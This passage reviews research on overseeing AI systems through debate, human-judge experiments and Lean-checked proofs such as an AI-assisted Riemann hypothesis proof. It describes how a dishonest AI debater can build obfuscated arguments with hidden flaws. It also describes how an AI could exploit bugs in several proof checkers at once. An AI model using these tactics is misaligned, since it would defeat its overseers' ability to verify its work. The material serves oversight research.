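In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with exploring an argument in this way. They had asked people to debate physics questions in front of human judges, and had found ways to counter several dishonest tricks. One trick was to make a vague claim and decide later what it meant. If an AI debater did this, its opponent could question a saved copy of that debater that did not know which part of the claim was in dispute. But Barnes and Christiano had no answer to what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

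They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factors by picking a number X and claiming that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, the honest one can only guess where to object, and will almost always pick a part with no factor in it.

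Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that finding factors is hard. They are more worried by the physics debates, where honest arguments were just as long and complicated as dishonest ones. To build a dishonest argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Repeating this gives the debater many plausible claims that together support the wrong answer. Some are false, but the debater doesn't know which.

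The judge hears almost the same thing whether or not the argument is sound. One side says that a mistake is unlikely, and the other says that there must be one somewhere. If one step in a thousand is wrong, checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought that many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

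Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025, called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, without having to say which are false. The prover must then pick an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues from there. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't reliably do this, so an obfuscated argument no longer helps it. The method works only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates are slightly off.

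According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The paper's own method covers the same arguments but protects the judge on every question. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them. Otherwise he picks one at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the remaining claim.

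Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 studies on a question support her, and she names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 studies support her, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob then has a better than 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim by picking one at random. If Alice names only 50 studies, a single false claim would overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. Li and colleagues would have Alice lose for relying on such a fragile argument.

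Bob's chance of reaching a false claim shrinks with each level. If it is 1/ρ at every level, then after d levels it is

(1/ρ)^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single repetition has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 repetitions, each with one human judgement, would raise that chance to 95%. Checking Alice's complete argument could mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million.

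But when all n claims have to be true, ρ equals n and the saving disappears. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than theirs if it can check claims only by asking for human judgements. The 1/J in the schedule example is therefore a general limit on arguments that fail if a single claim is false. Many safety arguments are like this, since one faulty valve can make a plant explode. For a formal proof, a computer can get round the limit by checking every step. In other cases, people could ask for several independent arguments for the same conclusion and rely on it only if most of them hold up.

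### Whether people can judge single steps

In theory, a debate can end with a person judging one small step without having seen most of the argument. William Saunders and colleagues tested something similar in 2020 by showing each judge a single step. Zhang and colleagues report that this exposed some invalid arguments, but that opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Small error rates may partly explain this. If judges correctly approved 95% of sound steps, all 20 steps of a sound argument would be approved only 36% of the time.

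A debate avoids this build-up of errors because the judge decides only one disputed step, but a mistake about that step can decide the whole debate. Repeating the debate with other judges will correct occasional slips, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and AI systems could learn to steer debates towards such mistakes. Debates still seem to help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still far below what a judge who makes no mistakes could achieve in theory.

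## Experiments in which people judged AI systems that knew more than they did

Someone who supervises a model with a million tokens in its context has usually read very few of them. Researchers have imitated this by having people judge answers about a text they have not read, with help from advisers who have. In the better experiments, people were more accurate when two skilled advisers argued against each other than when one argued alone. But the texts were short and careful readers could answer the questions, so the experiments tested the effect of missing information more than the limit on how much information people can combine.

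### Summaries of books the judges hadn't read

In an early experiment of this kind, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels, as described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, far too long for the model's context window. Software cut each book into sections, and the model summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries until only one was left. People compared two summaries of the same material and chose the better one, and the model learned from their choices. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, which at later stages was a series of summaries. Having people read whole books first would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

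For the final test, two people did read each of 40 popular books from 2020. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and more than 15% a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. The model's final summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single stage, because early mistakes carried through to the end.

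Some of these mistakes were almost impossible to catch from one section. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he had proposed marriage. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he was asking for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up slowly. A growing resentment may appear only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, and so be left out of the book summary. A judge could approve the summaries at every stage without noticing the omission. The method works better for isolated facts, since a person can trace one back through the summaries to the original passage.

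### Short debates that didn't help

Several later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 professional writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, in up to 500 characters with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

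The workers could open the story, but in 90 seconds an average reader can read only about 360 words. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations, which they could click to jump to the right place in the story. Adding the arguments didn't help further, and a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

One possible reason was that neither argument responded to the other, so the group added a round of counter-arguments. They also gave judges five minutes and kept only the best 16 of 32. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences could be due to chance. When the researchers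 rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the judges answered fewer questions, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

### Longer debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and debaters. Two debaters who could read the story defended opposite answers, and software marked their quotations as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

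The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions the adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or adviser in some of the 413 sessions.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI advisers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The 21 human judges saw three rounds of argument, totalling at most 900 words, about stories of around 7,000 tokens. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers.

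| Who argued | Correct with one adviser | Correct with two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

People who can read the whole story answer about 90% of such questions correctly, and judges of the best debates came close to that with far less reading. At normal speed, reading 900 words takes under four minutes, while reading a 7,000-token story takes about 22. In the debates between people, the quotations covered 3.5% of the story on average.

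The GPT-4 debates were no better than consultancy, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges believed a wrong answer 40% of the time when a human adviser argued for it, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4 also kept reusing the same quotations.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. This is the best evidence in these studies that debate could keep working as models improve. However, developers had trained the tested models to be honest, and a deceptive model might behave differently.

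Accuracy also hides how sure the judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judgment as

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1. One who gives the right answer 90% scores about −0.15 before the charge for extra rounds, but one who gives the wrong answer 90% scores −3.3. Debates between people averaged −0.89. The other three kinds of session averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so those judges would have scored better by refusing to take part. Confident mistakes and the charge for extra rounds had cancelled out the benefit of being right about three times in four.

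The researchers also looked at why judges went wrong, sometimes finding more than one reason for the same mistake. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the key passage. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. A quarter of the failed debates ended after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie. Making judges wait for one more round would be an easy improvement.

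### Why the longer debates worked

The main reason is probably that judges in the later studies started with less information. They had no text, so anything an adviser quoted was new to them. Parrish's judges had the story and quotations and already got about 75% right, so the arguments could help only a little.

The debaters in the later studies also had more chances to answer each other, and the judges had more training. Letting judges ask questions seems to have mattered less, since Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy among judges who only read a finished debate.

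Neither of the later studies included a group of people who saw only the quotations chosen by both sides. This omission is important because quotations, but not arguments, had helped in the first Parrish experiment. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has less of an advantage when judges can see the passage, and suggest that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

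Their own experiment hid no information from the judges, which were weaker AI models. The judges had to decide whether a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems were correct, with or without a second copy of that model acting as critic. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarizing them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. If this also holds for human supervisors, those with little time could get nearly all the benefit from the opening statement alone.

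### Checking a model that is usually right

Experiments are easier to interpret when the adviser is wrong half the time, but real assistants are right much more often, and their users know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more common case in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, so someone who expects a model to be right may look mainly for signs that it is.

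Their first study gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants discussed each question with GPT-3.5, which answered exactly three of the four correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% by accepting all the model's answers.

Each of the 192 people faced one wrong answer, and only 72 ended up right, fewer than if they had tossed a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had changed to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Those 40 are real successes of supervision, but people would have fewer contradictions to find in a model that was consistently wrong or carefully deceptive.

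Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them didn't reliably raise overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong, much as explanations for both sides did in Si's fact-checking experiment.

People had much more time in the second study. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online, up to 1,700 hours of work in total. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. For example, the list for a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral suggested looking up the two words on which the possible translations differed.

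The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. The participants were not experts, and some questions may have been too hard to settle in 20 minutes, but most workplaces would consider that much time per answer generous.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2022. People who talked to a model did better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This sensible strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

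### Judges who already have an opinion

Supervisors often already have views about the matter they are judging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate still works when they do. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, before and after talking to one GPT-4o adviser or two GPT-4o debaters.

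Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Many judges did change their answers during consultancy, but the changes nearly cancelled out. In the 448 consultancy sessions, 79 judges went from wrong to right and 85 went from right to wrong.

Advisers who were right persuaded 75% of the judges who disagreed with them, while advisers who were wrong persuaded 51%. But more judges had started out right than wrong, so the wrong advisers had more judges to mislead. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell the most, from 63.4% to 55.9% with a single adviser, while sceptics' accuracy rose slightly.

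*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment suggesting that this advantage may disappear when people are unsure. AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone supervising a system that knows far more than they do will often be unsure, so they will have little protection against being misled by a single persuasive adviser.

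The study by Carro and colleagues had the most judges of these, with 507 people. It covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and the imaging of black holes, and about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief. For example, someone might think that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. That person then had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and given up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the question in three rounds of up to 100 words each.

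Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. These figures are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Combining several people's judgments, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A majority vote reached 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further, so an organization using debate might do better to collect separate votes than to hold a meeting.

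Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of identical AI judges did slightly worse after discussing a debate, while panels of seven different judges did better. Companies that hope to replace human judges with cheap models should test those models on their own tasks first.

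Unlike the story debates, this experiment had no hidden text, and the debaters' advantage was their general knowledge and skill at arguing. The result therefore concerns expertise and prior belief, and it can't show whether debate makes up for the judge not having read a long document. A supervisor who was wrong as often as these judges, even after a debate, could not safely approve anything important.

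### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies varied the load on people's working memory, and the researchers tried to keep it low. Michael and colleagues displayed the quotations in a separate panel, in the order they appeared in the story, to help judges see how they fitted together. The judges who overlooked a clear argument may have forgotten it by the time they decided or never read it properly, and the data don't show which.

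The choice of questions matters even more. In their story debates, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This made the answer key reliable, but it also guaranteed that an ordinary person who had the relevant facts could combine them. A question as hard as Halford's five-way interactions would probably have been excluded.

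The stories were also less than a hundredth as long as a million-token context. A good debater can easily find the decisive sentence in 7,000 tokens, but in a million the honest debater might miss it or face an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The load is probably heavier in real supervision. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a person who approves an agent's actions must track its plan, goals, current state and past actions, and existing interfaces are not designed to support this.

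A better experiment could use sets of documents large enough to fill a current context window. Researchers would plant conflicts in some of the sets, such as the ward doors that lock when the sprinklers cut the power, so they would know the right answer without anyone having to read everything. An AI system would report whether each set was consistent, and people would decide whether to accept the report. The other sets would have no conflict, so that people couldn't succeed by rejecting every report.

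The number of facts needed to see the conflict should vary from two to five, while the amount of text on the screen stays the same. Some people would have the AI's report and a search tool, some would also have the relevant passages, and some would have the passages and a debate about them. In half the cases, people would have to remember six digits while they decided. Baddeley and Hitch used this method in the 1970s to take up part of people's working memory.

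If people given the passages did well regardless of how many facts were involved, missing information would be the main problem, and better search could solve much of it. If their accuracy fell sharply as the number of facts rose, and fell further while they were also remembering digits, the limit would be their ability to combine the facts. Debate might still help by breaking a conflict between five facts into steps that involve only two or three. If it didn't, people would have to rely on something other than their own understanding of the argument.

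The practical side is manageable. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial with a similar basic design, in which people reviewed 12 court cases each, with or without an AI assistant, and had at most ten minutes per case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85%, researchers need about 250 independent judgments in each condition:

7.84 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10² ≈ 247

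Testing four numbers of facts and three kinds of help, with and without digits, makes 24 conditions. At 250 judgments per condition, the experiment would need 6,000 judgments, or 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. Researchers would need more judgments if each person judged many cases, or if they wanted to measure precisely how the benefit of debate changes with the number of facts. But Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, so a first version would be about the size of their study.

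## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People who can't follow an argument can sometimes have a computer check it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. The release had no readable paper and consisted of 175,187 files of computer code with 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the files. Reading them at one line a second would take 201 days without a break. Mathematicians and programmers certified the proof the next day.

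The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a simple version: the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, and the error is never much larger than √n. Up to a million, these probabilities add up to about 78,627, and there are 78,498 primes. The difference of 129 is well below √n, which is 1,000. Before November, nobody could prove that the error stays this small for every n.

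*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) and some other reports mention a 250,000-page written proof. The figure comes from a joking footnote about a prose version that Alpöge generated for fun. It ran past that length, and he decided not to share it. Its first theorem began by explaining that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. The relevant length is about 17.4 million lines, because people checked the code.

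### Reading the statement

The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving software correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians think it means? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Programs can check the last three, but a person has to answer the first.

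Buzzard shows how easy it is to get a statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A Lean version about "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

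For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians have extended it to complex numbers. In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that any complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number such as −2 or −4.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the clauses by removing them one at a time. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, since ζ(−2) = 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and there it happens to be about −0.977. If that value had been 0, a statement without the exception for 1 would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. An early version lacked this exception until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

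Alpöge's code also proves a more general version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Altogether a person has to read about twenty lines, or one for every 870,000 lines in the release. Those lines use definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, so the reader also has to trust the library. That seems reasonable here, because specialists who had no part in the proof had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

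Many results in mathematics still lack such a short statement. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thought the best evidence that these were correct was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

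"Checked in Lean" can also refer to something other than a paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who assumed so would have been wrong about roughly one result in eight.

### What the programs checked

Compiling a proof this size takes a powerful machine. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all of Alpöge's files compiled without errors on the day of the release. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of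 people had also compiled them by the following afternoon and produced the same raw proof file.

Code that compiles may still prove the wrong thing. An author could redefine a symbol so that the last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but states something easier to prove. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs found that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. An author could also add the hypothesis as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland listed the axioms that the theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones.

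Several programs then checked every step from the raw proof, a 62-gigabyte file, so that nothing hidden in Alpöge's code could interfere. A checker called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't handle one of the definitions and returned no result, so Sutherland used a newer version. A third checker couldn't finish five files until he raised its limit on the number of steps.

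Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo each ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool based on the same AI that had helped find the proof, and got the same results. They used it to run programs whose results other people could reproduce. Using the same AI would have been worrying if they had asked it whether the proof was right.

### Why a small checker is enough

Most of Lean exists to help people write proofs. Only a small part, the kernel, has to decide whether a proof is valid. Here is a very short proof in Lean:

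```
theorem wet_street (Rain Wet : Prop)
    (rule : Rain → Wet) (fact : Rain) : Wet := rule fact
```

The text before `:=` is the statement that if rain makes the street wet, and it is raining, then the street is wet. The proof is `rule fact`, which applies the rule to the fact. The kernel checks that `rule` turns a proof of Rain into a proof of Wet, that `fact` is a proof of Rain, and that the result is a proof of Wet, as the statement requires. Lean would reject `fact rule`, because a fact can't be applied to a rule.

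The Riemann proof has a vast number of steps like this, many of them much more complicated. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it by name without the kernel checking its proof again. Nanoda checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems this way, without having to combine them all at once.

Since the kernel checks every step, it doesn't matter whether the author was careless, dishonest or far cleverer than the reader. The judge of a debate can miss a single flaw, but a kernel that works properly will find it wherever it is. A single mistake in the kernel can let through any theorem if it lets the kernel accept a contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

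### The bugs of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. The kernel rewrites some complicated definitions in a simpler form before checking them. This rewriting dropped any unused part of a definition before the kernel had checked it, so a proof could contain nonsense there and still be accepted.

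A week-old copy of nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language, also accepted the false proof. It had a bug unrelated to Lean's, and the proof exploited both. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the bug report, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed in the newest version. Even if two checkers are unlikely to share a bug by accident, they give less protection than one might expect, because an AI system can search for a bug in each and build a proof that exploits both.

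More bugs turned up over the following weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several in the kernel with an AI specialized in computer security, though nanoda caught all of them. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how, in September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a bogus proof of that theorem as checked. That bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so the separate checkers were essential.

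In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche can't accept a false theorem unless set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contains a contradiction. Another kernel, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust. A fault in the software that runs one is unlikely to affect the other.

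The reasoning is slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Claude wrote that proof and also helped write the Riemann proof that con-leche checked. But for a false Riemann proof to get through, the official kernel would have to be wrong about con-leche, con-leche would have to be wrong about the Riemann proof, and the other checkers would have to miss the error. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Aaronson also points out that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without Lean proofs, but none with them.

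### Shorter proofs and what people understood

Within a week, people had made the proof much shorter. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that volunteers trimmed about a fifth of the original. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two editions they had rewritten with Claude.

| Version | Lines | Reading time at one line a second |
|---|---|---|
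| Original, 20 November | 17.4 million | 201 days |
| After trimming by volunteers, 26 November | 13.7 million | 159 days |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 to 478,000 | 3.5 to 5.5 days |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 21 hours |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a lower figure for the length of the readable edition than Dehaye does. Rubinstein also checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The compact edition proves the same five theorems as the original, so people could trust it without comparing the two line by line.

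Nobody can understand Lean at a line a second, and shorter code doesn't necessarily explain anything. Rubinstein therefore produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it derives from thirteen other assumptions. It doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several other attempts to explain the proof, including a 73-page account that states which steps readers must take on trust, and quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

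Alpöge was in much the same position. He had guided Claude towards the central idea but admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics it then used.

A proof that people can read is not necessarily easier to check. Alpöge's unreadable proof took a day to check. On the day it was released, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months reading the draft without settling whether it was right. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

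### When the paper and the code disagree

Alpöge published no paper that could differ from his code. OpenAI, however, released both a written proof and a Lean version in September 2026, when it announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two don't match and that the Lean version therefore can't be used to verify the written proof.

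They show how this can happen with a small example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote an incorrect proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted this proof even though the original argument was wrong.

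In OpenAI's paper, one step limits the size of a function's derivatives up to order m, using the derivatives of another function, F, up to order m + 4. The Lean version proves only a weaker limit, which needs the derivatives of F up to order m + 5. The written version of this step seems to be correct all the same. It breaks the function into waves and adds up their contributions. A wave with frequency k contributes at most a constant times

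|k|^m × (1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)^−(m+4) ≤ (1 + |k|)^−3

The first factor comes from taking m derivatives, the second from the equation that the function solves, and the third from the smoothness of F. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies at distance r from zero grows in proportion to r. The total is therefore comparable to the sum of 1/r², which is finite.

At another step, the two versions use different arguments to bound the same quantity, with formulas that are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. But the differences matter to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its steps, because a step that appears only in the paper hasn't been formally checked. The guides to the Riemann proof carry the same risk, since an AI system could write a convincing explanation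 of an argument that isn't the one in the code.

### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can read in full since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them.

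In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had surveyed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color conjecture, meaning read it through and seen that it was right. He argued that anyone who accepted the proof was relying partly on a kind of computer experiment, and that calling the result a theorem would change what mathematicians meant by "proof". Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people may need to survey a proof to recognize it as one, but that this isn't what makes it a proof.

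In one respect, the Riemann proof is a harder case for Teller's side than Appel and Haken's proof. Appel and Haken understood their argument and left only the individual cases to the machine, whereas nobody could explain the whole Riemann argument when it appeared. But the evidence that the Riemann proof is correct is much better. Appel and Haken relied on programs written for their own problem, while the checkers for the Riemann proof are general tools that have been tried on a great many other theorems, and some come with proofs of their own correctness.

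Human proofs can also be too long for one person to check. The classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and mathematicians trusted it for years because different specialists had checked different parts. With a formal proof, readers have to trust a few programs and the formal statement of the theorem instead of many people, which is probably an improvement for proofs this long.

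### Why mathematicians still want to understand

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) is about the Navier–Stokes result, but its argument applies equally to the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp and use. In the past, the two usually went together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. In their view, an AI system that supplies only the logical proof has answered the question without solving the problem.

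This seems too strict for people who only need the answer. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds for everyone who uses the test, whether or not they know why. People have also built on the Riemann proof before fully understanding it. Within ten days, Axiom had extended the proof's method to families of related functions, though the extension still relies on three published theorems that nobody has formalized for it.

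In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) makes a better case for understanding, because he asks what mathematicians want from a proof besides certainty. He describes five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their work, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. Tao calls the later work "digestion". AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so he expects proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them.

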